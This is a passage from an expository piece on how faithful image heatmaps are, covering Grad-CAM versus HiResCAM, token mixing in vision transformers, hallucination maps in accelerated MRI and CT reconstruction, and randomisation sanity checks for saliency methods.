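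Draelos and Carin also compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on models that had not been blinded. They trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that skip the averaging step and end in one fully connected layer, which makes HiResCAM provably exact. Grad-CAM's maps differed from HiResCAM's for all 20 classes of object. The average distance between the two ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet variant. These distances are hard to interpret on their own, so the researchers also asked online workers to compare 250 pairs of maps. For dogs, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlighted region larger in 71 per cent of answers and HiResCAM's in 14 per cent. For potted plants, they judged Grad-CAM's larger in 22 per cent and HiResCAM's in 68 per cent. Grad-CAM therefore often enlarges the region, but not consistently enough for an auditor to correct the error simply by shrinking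 it.

The workers also tended to see Grad-CAM's maps as more focused on the object, by 80 per cent to 13 per cent for sofas. People comparing the two maps by eye could easily have preferred Grad-CAM's, even though it was less faithful.

In chest CT scans, the error changed which part of the body the network appeared to use. HiResCAM maps for two lung abnormalities highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM maps from the same network highlighted the heart and the body wall. These are selected examples, so they don't give an error rate. But a doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network for relying on the wrong organ.

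Computing both maps as a check takes little extra computation, since they need the same gradients. If they disagree about a region, the averaging has affected the Grad-CAM map. The enlargement may still be misleading even when the maps agree.

### Vision transformers

Rao and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. These networks divide a photograph into patches and keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. In every layer, attention lets each token take in information from all the others, so an ordinary vision transformer has no blind region. A related question for these networks is whether the evidence in a patch's token came from that patch.

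In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) report that the tokens over one part of an image often carry information about other parts. They used simple classifiers to predict attributes such as wing colour from the tokens over one part of a bird. If tokens were local, the wing's tokens should predict wing attributes much better than the head's tokens do. In seven pretrained networks, the matching part's tokens did better by only 0.017 to 0.036 in average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

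This could be because birds with dark heads often have dark wings, so the researchers repeated the test while blocking attention between the parts in every layer. The advantage rose to between 0.040 and 0.070. For photographs of faces, where attributes such as wearing a hat and smiling are less closely linked, it rose from at most 0.061 to at least 0.241. Much of the information in a part's tokens had therefore come from elsewhere in the picture.

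A classifier doesn't have to use all the information its tokens contain. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested whether this affects the explanations of five transformer classifiers, which assign the evidence for a decision to parts of the picture. When they replaced a part's pixels with a plain colour, a blur or noise, the classifiers still assigned that part 62 to 108 per cent of its original evidence.

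Some of this could come from the replacement pixels, since a blurred wing still looks a little like a wing. Tomczyk and colleagues controlled for that by building two versions of their own classifier. The version with full attention retained 86.0 per cent of the evidence after they painted over a part in a plain colour. The version that processed each part separately retained 5.9 per cent, none of which could have come from other parts. Processing parts separately reduced accuracy on bird photographs only slightly, from 92.6 to 91.9 per cent.

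They also ran the existing classifiers on isolated parts without retraining them, and accuracy fell sharply, from 88.8 to 55.9 per cent for PDiscoFormer. Part of that drop was probably due to unfamiliar input, because retraining PDiscoFormer on isolated parts brought its accuracy back up to 85.1 per cent. The test that removes a part's pixels is therefore better evidence that the explanations were wrong about which parts of the image the classifiers used.

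These classifiers have built-in explanations, so the percentages don't apply directly to a Grad-CAM map of an ordinary vision transformer. But such a map also places heat according to token position. Blocking attention to one part of the picture in every layer would make the model blind to that part, and the same test could then measure how much heat Grad-CAM puts there.

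## How do imaging researchers tell measured detail from invented detail?

Blind-region tests depend on pixels that cannot affect a model's score. Similarly, some changes inside a patient would not alter any of a medical scanner's readings, so no one can tell from the readings whether those changes are there. Imaging researchers have developed ways to separate detail that a scan supports from detail that software adds, and some of these methods could be useful for heatmaps.

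Software adds detail because fast and low-dose scans collect too little data to determine an image. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), for example, records an image as a set of spatial frequencies, from broad gradients to fine stripes, and an accelerated scan skips many of them. The usual description of a scan is

$$y = Hf + n$$

Here *f* is the true image, *H* describes how the scanner turns an image into readings, *n* is noise, and *y* is the list of readings. In earlier formulas, *f* stood for a model and *H* for heat. Reconstruction means working back from *y* to *f*. When there are fewer readings than pixels, many images fit the same readings, so the software needs a prior, an assumption about what images usually look like, to choose among them. The prior can be a simple rule, such as "neighbouring pixels tend to be similar", or a neural network can learn it from thousands of earlier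 scans.

### Measurement space and null space

Suppose a scanner measures only the average of two pixels, and the reading is 0.5. The images (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) all fit. If the software returns the second one, we can split it into two parts:

$$(0.9,\ 0.1) = (0.5,\ 0.5) + 0.4 \times (1,\ -1)$$

The first part lies in the measurement space, the patterns that affect the readings, and the second lies in the null space, every change that leaves the readings the same. Any multiple of (1, −1) averages to zero, so the reading would still be 0.5 if the 0.4 were 0 or −0.4. The contrast between the two pixels therefore comes entirely from the prior.

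Detail supplied by the prior may still be correct. If the left pixel were 0.8 brighter than the right one in every image that could be scanned, the prior would supply exactly what is missing from the reading. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with handwritten digits. The researchers shrank images from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained a network to restore them. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, even for digits left out of the training, because no two images in the collection had the same shrunken version. When the researchers added noise, different images became compatible with the same measurement and false shapes appeared, with more of them at the higher noise level.

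### Hallucination maps

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues used this split in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) to map where a reconstruction's prior has caused errors. They start with the pseudoinverse, which builds an image from the readings and sets the null-space component to zero. In the two-pixel case, it gives (0.5, 0.5).

Real scanners also record some patterns very faintly. If a pattern reaches the readings at a hundredth of its strength, recovering it means multiplying by 100, which multiplies the noise too. The truncated pseudoinverse leaves out patterns below a chosen strength:

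$$H_P^{+}\,y = \sum_{k=1}^{P} \frac{v_k \cdot y}{s_k}\,u_k$$

Here the *u*ₖ are image patterns, ordered from the most to the least strongly recorded, *v*ₖ is the pattern that *u*ₖ produces in the readings, and *s*ₖ is how strongly *u*ₖ is recorded. Patterns after the *P*th belong to a generalised null space, because the readings can't determine them reliably.

For a reconstruction *f̂*, the measurement part and the null part are

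$$\hat f_{\text{meas}} = H_P^{+}H\hat f, \qquad \hat f_{\text{null}} = \hat f - \hat f_{\text{meas}}$$

and the two hallucination maps are

$$M_{\text{meas}} = \hat f_{\text{meas}} - H_P^{+}y, \qquad M_{\text{null}} = [\,\hat f_{\text{null}} \neq 0\,]\,(\hat f_{\text{null}} - f_{\text{null}})$$

where the square bracket is 1 at pixels that meet the condition and 0 elsewhere. If the true pixels were (0.3, 0.7), the reconstruction (0.9, 0.1) would have an empty measurement map, since its average is right. Its null map would be (0.4, −0.4) − (−0.2, 0.2) = (0.6, −0.6). A reconstruction of (0.9, 0.3) averages 0.6 instead of 0.5, so its measurement map would be (0.1, 0.1).

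The bracket ensures that the truncated pseudoinverse's output never counts as a hallucination, because the method uses no prior. But it can still produce a poor image. For true pixels of (0.3, 0.7), it returns a flat grey and loses the real difference between them.

We can compute the measurement map from the readings alone, but the null map requires the true image. Researchers can therefore compute the null map only in simulations or when a fuller scan of the same object exists, so it isn't available to a radiologist looking at a new patient.

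Bhadra and colleagues simulated MRI scans that skipped about two-thirds of the data. They compared a U-Net, a type of network that converts one image into another, with two methods that use no training images. One of these, total variation, favours images with few changes in brightness. The other, deep image prior, relies on the structure of an untrained network. The U-Net had learned from 2,500 scans of adult brains. The researchers tested all three methods on 69 adult scans and 69 scans from a study of children with epilepsy, then measured how closely each reconstruction matched the true image in the regions with the strongest null-space errors. The scores are medians, and 1 would be a perfect match:

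| Test scans | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net's advantage nearly disappeared on the children's scans, and in one example the U-Net produced distinct false structures that the other two methods did not. The children's images also came from different scanners, so age may not fully explain the drop.

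All the methods also produced one false structure that the null map left out, because the structure came from errors in the simulated readings, not from a prior. A hallucination map thus separates errors by cause, and an error it leaves out could matter just as much to a patient.

### False detail that fits the readings

Researchers can use the scanner's formula to calculate the readings a reconstruction would produce, then compare them with the actual readings. Iagaru and colleagues call a reconstruction consistent if the difference is no larger than noise could produce. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) applies a statistical version of this check to computed tomography (CT), which builds images from X-rays taken at many angles. It draws several reconstructions from a generative model and checks each against the readings. The reconstructions that fitted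 the readings were closer to the true image.

Iagaru and colleagues prove what it has to miss. Suppose the noise is always smaller than ε, and a consistent method adds a false detail *d* to the true image. The true image and the false one both fit the same readings to within ε, so the readings they predict can differ by at most 2ε. For a linear scanner, this means

$$\|Hd\| \leq 2\varepsilon$$

A consistent method can therefore hallucinate only details that barely affect the readings, so the check can't catch them.

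Some hallucination is provably unavoidable. In the two-pixel case with values between 0 and 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit a reading of 0.5. A method that returns the midpoint is equally far from both, and one that gets closer to the first gets further from the second. In general, any consistent method that commits to a narrow range of answers must hallucinate for some true image, and the invented details can be up to nearly half as large as the difference between the two most different images that fit the reading. Removing this limit requires better readings or a narrower range of possible images, and a better network provides neither.

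To find out which details are at risk, Iagaru and colleagues copy a detail from another scan, keep only its null-space part, and blend it into the image. If the result looks realistic, the readings can't rule it out. They could add a cyst to a brain MRI taken at eight times the normal speed. When they simulated a scan of the altered image, the U-Net's reconstruction did not show the cyst. A tumour-like mass, by contrast, left a clear trace in the readings, and its null-space part looked quite different from the original mass. In satellite pictures enlarged four times, the low-resolution image was not enough to determine whether some buildings were in good condition. Trying to remove a group of houses only blurred them, so the low-resolution image did contain evidence that the houses existed.

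### How often does it happen?

The answer depends partly on what counts as a hallucination, and *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that no definition is universally accepted. Bhadra and colleagues count errors caused by the prior. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* counts reconstructions that don't fit the readings, which excludes all the hallucinations in Iagaru and colleagues' theorems that do fit them. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a paper on enlarging ordinary pictures, counts both unsupported additions and changes to existing details.

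In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration report some of the few actual rates of hallucination. They compared restored images with full-quality references, one small patch at a time, and measured how well each pair of patches agreed at each spatial frequency. Agreement normally weakens at higher frequencies, which carry finer detail, and the method flags a patch if agreement weakens at too low a frequency. They set the limit using examples of hallucinations they had marked by hand.

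They then tested two networks that enlarge CT images four times. Both had trained on images processed with a smooth filter, so images processed with a sharp filter were unfamiliar. Each test covered 12,032 patches from one patient:

| Method | Smooth images, patches flagged | Sharp images, patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SRGAN | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| Bicubic interpolation | 36.8% | 39.0% |

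Bicubic interpolation, in the last row, uses no learned model of anatomy and can't draw a false blood vessel, yet the method flagged it far more often than either network. This is probably because of blur, since Kc and colleagues also count the loss of real structure as hallucination. All their percentages are therefore rates of local disagreement with the reference, and only some of that disagreement is invented detail.

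In a smaller MRI test, the method flagged 22 per cent of a U-Net's patches for scans at three times the normal speed. The test used only four scans, and the method missed some errors, including distorted folds of the brain that Bhadra and colleagues' maps also missed.

Ordinary measures of image quality are poor at detecting invented detail. SR-WGAN scored better than SRGAN on the standard measures but had more flagged patches. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) found that, on the measures it tested, the scores of reliable and hallucinated reconstructions overlapped almost completely. *Hallucination Score* (2025) shows enlarged photographs in which people noticed invented detail but the worse image scored better on the usual measures. Ryou and colleagues instead use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures,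 to check whether the content of an enlarged picture is supported by the original. The results agreed well with human judgements, but this method also requires the original.

Haller, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, judge that hallucinations are "probably rare" in clinical scans run at the usual two to four times normal speed. The evidence for this is thin, since only 27 of the 93 published studies they collected by asking vendors about their tools clearly examined small lesions separately.

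Iagaru and colleagues cite a less reassuring clinical comparison by Hakim and colleagues. A reconstruction tool called Deep Resolve Boost introduced new artefacts in 84.8 per cent of accelerated sequences, although image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases. The two accounts may not conflict, because most artefacts need not look like disease, but in two of the patients the new artefacts could have been mistaken for abnormal tissue.

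### Do radiologists notice?

Haller and colleagues expect that radiologists would usually recognise a hallucination, because it may have an odd anatomical shape or appear in only one slice or one type of image. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs a study. The two patients with false marks partly support it, since other images from the same examinations showed no lesion. One of the researchers heads a company called AI Medical, and another has stock or stock options in Subtle Medical.

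In one of Kc and colleagues' CT examples, a network turned a single loop of bowel into two. They report that this became clear only after a careful comparison with the reference image. Radiologists usually can't make that comparison, because the accelerated scan replaces the standard one. Missing lesions are probably harder to notice than false ones. Haller and colleagues show a patient whose tiny brain metastases seemed to vanish on an AI-accelerated scan but reappeared on the next standard scan.

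Added sharpness can still help readers find real detail. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images*, three readers looked for tiny bleeds in the brain. Their average detection score was 0.690 with AI-sharpened images and 0.645 with AI reconstruction that lacked the sharpening step. All three readers had fewer false alarms with the sharpened images. The study did not test whether the readers could recognise invented detail.

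### A heatmap as a reconstruction

These imaging studies did not test attribution maps, so applying their findings to heatmaps is an inference. The coarse map corresponds to the scanner's readings, and the upsampler to the reconstruction method. The upsampler's prior is whatever determines where the detail goes, usually the guide together with a fixed or learned rule.

A refined map *A* should satisfy *DA* = *c*, where *c* is the coarse map and *D* averages each block of 32 by 32 pixels. For a heatmap of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives 49 equations for 50,176 values, so the null space has 50,127 dimensions. The coarse map fixes the average of each block and leaves 1,023 degrees of freedom within it.

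The pseudoinverse of *D* copies each cell's value over its block, so the blocky map from nearest-neighbour upsampling is the only enlargement with no null-space part. Bilinear interpolation already uses a prior that heat changes smoothly between cells. We can see everything an upsampler has put into the null space by subtracting each block's average from the pixels in that block of the refined map.

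### Shrink and compare

The equivalent consistency check for heatmaps is to average the refined map back down to 7 by 7 and compare it with the original coarse map. This doesn't require the true heatmap and takes almost no computation. It detects an upsampler that has moved heat between cells, such as one trained on segmentation that evens out the heat between a dog's head and body.

The result depends on how we shrink the map. If a row of three cells has the values 0, 1 and 0, bilinear enlargement gives the middle block an average of 0.75 and each neighbour 0.125, so plain interpolation seems to have moved a quarter of the heat. If we instead read off the values at the cell centres, we get 0, 1 and 0 again. It would be sensible to run a plain bilinear map through the same test and see how much more the guided map deviates. Measurement noise can't explain a mismatch, because the same network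 and photograph normally give the same 49 numbers in the coarse map.

Passing the test is weak evidence. We could take a photograph of a bicycle, subtract the average brightness from each block, and add what remains to the blocky heatmap of a dog. Every block average would stay the same, so the result would pass perfectly even though it showed a bicycle frame across the dog. The test can't detect fine edges within a cell because they are in the null space. It also can't detect errors in the coarse map itself, such as heat that Grad-CAM puts on a region the network can't use.

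### Swap the guide

The guide-swap test keeps the coarse map but gives the upsampler a different guide image. Suppose a cell with the value 0.5 covers two pixels, and the upsampler assigns them (0.9, 0.1) with the original guide and (0.1, 0.9) with a mirrored one. Both results average 0.5, so both pass the shrink test. Since nothing about the model has changed, the guide alone determined which pixel got the higher value.

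We can calculate the standard deviation of the heat at each pixel across several guides, such as a mirrored photograph, an unrelated one and a plain grey image. A high value marks detail that depends on the guide. In this example it is 0.4 at both pixels. We can also shrink the difference between two versions to see whether the guide moved heat between cells or only within them.

*Multi-Source Static CT with Adaptive Fluence Modulation to Minimize Hallucinations* (2025) does something similar with simulated head scans. The method uses a tenth of the X-ray dose for a first scan, then generates many images that fit the readings. The standard deviation across these images, with bone masked out, serves as a hallucination map. The remaining dose goes mainly to the X-ray sources whose beams cross the uncertain areas. A guide swap is a harsher test because it replaces part of the prior, while the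 CT method varies only the random choices within one prior.

Neither can reveal an error that stays the same in every version. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* distinguishes false content that fluctuates between runs from false content that is consistent, and a spread map shows only the fluctuating kind. In heatmaps, the diamonds from bilinear interpolation would remain after every guide swap, as would edges that the attribution formula had already copied into the map.

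The test can also give a false alarm. An unrelated photograph may make a learned upsampler behave in ways it never would with a matching one, especially if the upsampler compares the guide with the network's features. Mirrored or slightly shifted guides are less disruptive, but they change fewer edges. An edge that moves with the guide can also still be correct.

### Query the model again

Determining whether the classifier used such an edge requires new data from the model. This data is easier to get for heatmaps than for scans, because running a classifier again takes little compute and exposes nobody to radiation.

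The most direct test is to cover part of the photograph and measure how far the class score falls. Suppose the refined map gives one half of a cell a heat of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, with the boundary along the edge of an ear. If covering the hot half lowers the score much more than covering the other half, that would support the edge. If the score falls equally for both, that would suggest the upsampler divided the cell according to the guide and not the model. Repeating the test with a blur, a plain colour and noise helps rule out effects of the covering itself. Deletion and insertion scores apply the same principle to pixels across a whole picture.

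We can also shift the photograph. Suppose a cell covers 32 columns of pixels, with a refined heat of 0.9 in the first 16 and 0.1 in the rest, and the next cell is 0.1 throughout. If a shift moves the cell 8 columns to the right, it covers 8 hot columns and 24 cool ones, so its value should be (8 × 0.9 + 24 × 0.1)/32 = 0.3. If the heat in the original cell had been an even 0.5, the new value would be (24 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.1)/32 = 0.4. Both versions fit the original coarse map, but they predict different maps after the shift. Zooming in measures more detail because it places more cells over the ear. AnyUp trains on crops for a similar reason.

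These predictions assume that a cell's value is the average of the fine heat inside its block. That is a rough approximation at best when receptive fields are as wide as ResNet-50's. The network may also respond differently to a shifted or zoomed photograph, a drawback that FeatUp and CAMERAS share.

Covering one region at a time can miss detail that matters when the evidence is redundant. If a classifier needs only one ear and the dog has two, covering either ear leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant, even though covering them together would lower it. We can test pairs of regions, but the number of combinations grows quickly, so an auditor will have to choose a few edges to test that matter to the conclusion.

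### No true heatmap

All the imaging methods assume that a true object exists. The patient has either one loop of bowel or two, and a slower scan or another type of image can usually show which. This assumption lets Bhadra and colleagues define the null-space error as the difference between two images, even when nobody has the second one.

A heatmap has no such object until someone specifies the question it should answer. In Sarpong and Commey's one-variable example, the input matters a great deal if we ask what raising it from 0 added, but hardly at all if we ask what a small change would do now. Both answers are correct. In the example of the two ears, each ear contributes nothing if we remove one at a time, but together they contribute everything, and a rule that shares the credit equally would give each of them half. The true null-space part of the heatmap would differ with the question,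 so "invented detail" has a definite meaning only after we choose one.

The scanner's formula *H* also comes from physics, and researchers can test it on objects they have built. The corresponding formula for heatmaps, *DA* = *c*, is a convention. Nothing in a classifier guarantees that the heatmap's 49 cells are averages of some finer map. If they aren't, a refined map can satisfy the equation exactly even though the model contains no fine-grained quantity to check it against. Covering experiments avoid this problem because they measure a fall in the model's score, which doesn't depend on whether a finer map exists.

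## Does the heatmap change when the model is randomised?

We can run a randomisation test without knowing the correct heatmap. We compute a trained network's heatmap for a picture, replace some or all of the network's weights with random numbers, and compute the heatmap for the same picture again. If the two look alike, the original heatmap is poor evidence of what the network had learned. In A = U(a(f, x), x), this test changes f and keeps both copies of x, whereas a guide swap keeps f and changes only the copy of x passed directly to U.

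### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced several forms of the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, then also randomised each layer below in turn, down to the one that receives the pixels. In layer-by-layer randomisation, they randomised one layer and kept the others as trained, to find out which layers a heatmap depends on. For label randomisation, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. The network could only memorise the shuffled labels, so although it learned more than 95 per cent of them, it did no better than guessing on new pictures.

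Their main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and they randomised its weights in 17 stages. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST). They ran label randomisation only on the small networks.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed both when the researchers randomised the model's weights and when they trained it on random labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed under random weights, however many layers the researchers randomised. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable pictures with trained weights and with completely random ones. Anyone using the picture to check whether the trained network relied on the right bones would have reached the same conclusion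 about the random network.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores changed. The outline comes from multiplying by the input. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied pictures by random numbers instead of gradients, the pictures' structure still dominated the result, especially for digits on an empty background.

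In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed the cause by removing the multiplication from integrated gradients. Without it, the maps of an Inception network looked random from the third stage of randomisation onwards, and their structural similarity to the original map was about half what it was with the multiplication.

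### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector uses a fixed formula to mark sudden changes in brightness, with no training and no classifier. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output strikingly resembled several kinds of heatmap. Guided backpropagation and its variants matched it most closely, and randomising the model changed their heatmaps least. When the researchers erased everything except the edges from a photograph, the heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much like the originals.

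Networks do use edges, so a heatmap that resembles an edge detector's output may still be correct. But the randomisation results make the resemblance suspicious. A viewer may easily take the outline of a beak as the reason for the answer "bird", even though an edge detector, which has no information about birds, would have drawn the same outline.

Adebayo and colleagues also show that ordinary gradients can highlight edges in a very simple untrained network, which slides one filter across the picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. A single row of pixels shows why. Suppose the pixels are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the filter doubles each pixel and subtracts its right-hand neighbour. The five responses are 0.1, 0.1, −0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, so the ReLU turns off the third. The gradient of the total is then 1 at the second and fifth pixels, which are in flat areas, but −1 at the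 third and 2 at the fourth, which are on either side of the edge.

An untrained network can respond to edges, and a faithful heatmap should then show them. A gradient map that does so is correct, because it shows the true gradients of the network's output. Similar maps before and after randomisation therefore don't always mean that the method has failed.

### Pictures on which the maps should agree

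Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can confound the test. In an MNIST picture, the digit is the only thing there is to highlight, so correct heatmaps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. They propose comparing the maps across several tasks in which the same picture could occur. With *H*(*x*, *M*) for the heatmap of picture *x* in model *M*, *M*ₜ for a model trained on task *t* and *M*₀ for a random one, the effect of training is

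$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(H(x, M_t) - H(x, M_0)\big)\Pr(t \mid x)$$

When the task was to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on complete digits. In another experiment, each picture contained a digit and a geometric shape. One network learned to identify the digit and another the shape, and each network's map highlighted the object relevant to its task.

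They then paired photographs from ten ImageNet classes so that only one photograph in each pair determined the label. They trained a ResNet-18 further on these pairs, and it reached a test accuracy of about 77 per cent. In one example with an espresso, the guided backpropagation map from this model highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a random network, and from the same ResNet-18 before the extra training, highlighted both photographs.

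These results show that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the model, which fits Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutional layers remove part of the copied photograph. But the evidence consists of example maps for two methods. The proposed criterion is also easy to meet, since a difference on one task can make Λ non-zero even if the maps are the same on every other task.

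The highlighted object changed in these examples, but the fine edges within the espresso cup could still be copied from the photograph. The method's failures on ordinary photographs also still matter to an auditor who works with them, however it performs on specially built ones.

Yona and Greenfeld's objection is stronger against label randomisation on MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit when the network had learned random labels. But a network that memorises digits can tell them apart only by their strokes, because the background is the same in every picture. So a map that covers the digit may be right for this network too.

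### Choosing a similarity measure

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by heat, one with the signs of the scores and one without. The third compared the directions of edges, and the fourth was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures window by window.

Keeping the signs of the attributions makes a large difference for integrated gradients. Its signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the unsigned one reflected the outline that people could still see. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite an earlier reply in which Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients passes if the signs are kept. It is sensible to compare the values in the form the heatmap displays.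 If it shows absolute values, viewers can't see that the signs have changed, so the unsigned comparison is the relevant one.

SSIM has a different problem. For each window in maps *A* and *B*, it multiplies two factors. One compares the average heat and equals 1 if the averages are the same. The other is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+C}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+C}$$

where cov is the covariance of the two maps in the window, var is the variance of each, and *C* is a small constant that depends on the range of values. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance can't be negative, the expected score is lowest for maps that are unrelated to each other. Suppose two noisy windows have the same average and a variance of 0.1, and *C* is 0.0036. With no covariance, the score is 0.0036/0.2036, or about 0.02. Random noise would therefore do extremely well in a randomisation test that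 uses SSIM.

The researchers prove similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between rescaled maps. Two unrelated noise maps that average zero would have a squared difference of 2, and gradient maps came close to that value. So the gradient's good results may come as much from noise as from what the network learned. A control for this would be to train the same kind of network twice and compare the two gradient maps. If they differed as much as the maps from the trained and randomised networks, the change under randomisation would be little evidence that the gradient reflects what the network learned. Computing the gradient twice on one network wouldn't work as a control, because it gives the same map each time.

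For smooth maps, SSIM can instead be too high. Suppose two windows have the same average and a variance of only 0.0001, and the heat rises to the left in one and to the right in the other. Their covariance is −0.0001, so the score is (−0.0002 + 0.0036)/(0.0002 + 0.0036), or 0.89, although the slopes are exactly opposite. Enlarged Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so small windows contain little variation. This probably helps explain why Grad-CAM's SSIM scores clustered at the top with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, even though Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passes.

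Differences between measures also complicate the comparison with text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested integrated gradients on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The median similarity between the word scores before and after randomisation was close to zero, with or without the multiplication by the input. They explain that the model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and that the positive and negative scores for those numbers cancel when they are added into one score per word.

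This is a plausible reason why the input affects text heatmaps less. But they used cosine similarity for text, which accounts for sign, and SSIM for images. With signed rank correlation, the similarity between the original and randomised image maps also fell to about zero once the last layer was random, so part of the contrast between text and images comes from the choice of measure.

### Randomising only the last layer

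Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested heatmaps of their brain-scan classifier on 60 images, with five random draws of the weights. They began with the classifier head, the final part that turns features into class scores, and then randomised progressively deeper blocks. The table shows the size of the rank correlation with the original map, ignoring whether it was positive or negative:

| Method | Head only | Down to a middle block | Down to a shallow block |
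|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

Eigen-CAM was bound to score 1.000, because the feature maps it uses don't change when the layers above them are randomised. Its correlation fell to 0.387 once the randomisation reached the deeper blocks, so its map depends on learned features, but not on how the classifier uses them to choose a class. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM as similar to edge detectors, with maps determined largely by the image and not by what the model learned, which is too strong a claim for Eigen-CAM.

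LayerCAM's high score is more surprising, since it uses gradients. It differs from HiResCAM mainly in setting negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by the feature maps. Suppose two feature maps have the values 5 and 4 at one position and 1 and 3 at another. If a random head gives them gradients of 1 and −1, HiResCAM shows 1 at the first position and 0 at the second. If the gradients are −1 and 1, it shows 0 and 2, so the hot spot moves. LayerCAM shows 5 and 1 with the first gradients and 4 and 3 with the second, so the first position is hotter either way. Removing the negative terms leaves a map of where the layer is most active, much as guided backpropagation's altered rule leaves a copy of the photograph. But Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran LayerCAM only on the deepest layer, although its designers intended it for earlier layers too.

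SplitLRP, a newer method, may be at risk for a similar reason. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a trained network into two networks without negative weights, so that the original output is the difference between their outputs. SplitLRP then applies layer-wise relevance propagation to both networks, starting from the class score. Because no weight is negative, the method divides relevance into positive fractions at every layer.

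Passing credit down through several layers can erase where it started. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60 per cent of its credit to the neuron directly below it and 40 per cent to the other. If all the credit starts at the first neuron, the first and second positions hold 50.4 and 49.6 per cent after three layers. If it all starts at the second, those shares are reversed. A map built this way would look nearly the same for every class, and for a random head. Real convolutional layers mix credit only locally, so this is an inference from the rule, not a test result. Zimmermann and Loho's main comparison covers faithfulness, localisation and robustness, none of which would reveal the problem directly, as randomising the head would.

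The correlations in the last column of the table are harder to interpret because unrelated heatmaps can correlate by chance, in either direction. For maps with 64 independent cells, the average absolute correlation would be about 0.10. Neighbouring cells usually have similar values, so a map may have fewer independent regions, and with only about ten the average would be about 0.27. Many of the scores for deeper randomisation may therefore be close to what unrelated maps would get. Adebayo and colleagues checked that gradient maps and random noise scored close to zero on all their measures, but their noise had an independent value at every pixel, which makes it a poor model of a coarse map.

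Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues avoid ranking the methods at the deeper stages because the results varied too much between random draws. The head-only test gives a clearer result, with standard deviations of at most 0.028. It is also more relevant to an auditor, because it checks whether the map depends on how the classifier reaches a class score.

### The conflict with occlusion

Binder and colleagues object that randomisation tests and occlusion tests rank methods differently. For their occlusion test, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They replaced the 30 patches that each heatmap scored highest with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test roughly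 reversed this order.

The noise in gradient maps is part of their explanation. They also argue that a correct heatmap should sometimes survive randomisation. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When the researchers randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, much of the information bypassed that layer, so the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap also hardly changed, which was correct because the model still behaved much as it had before.

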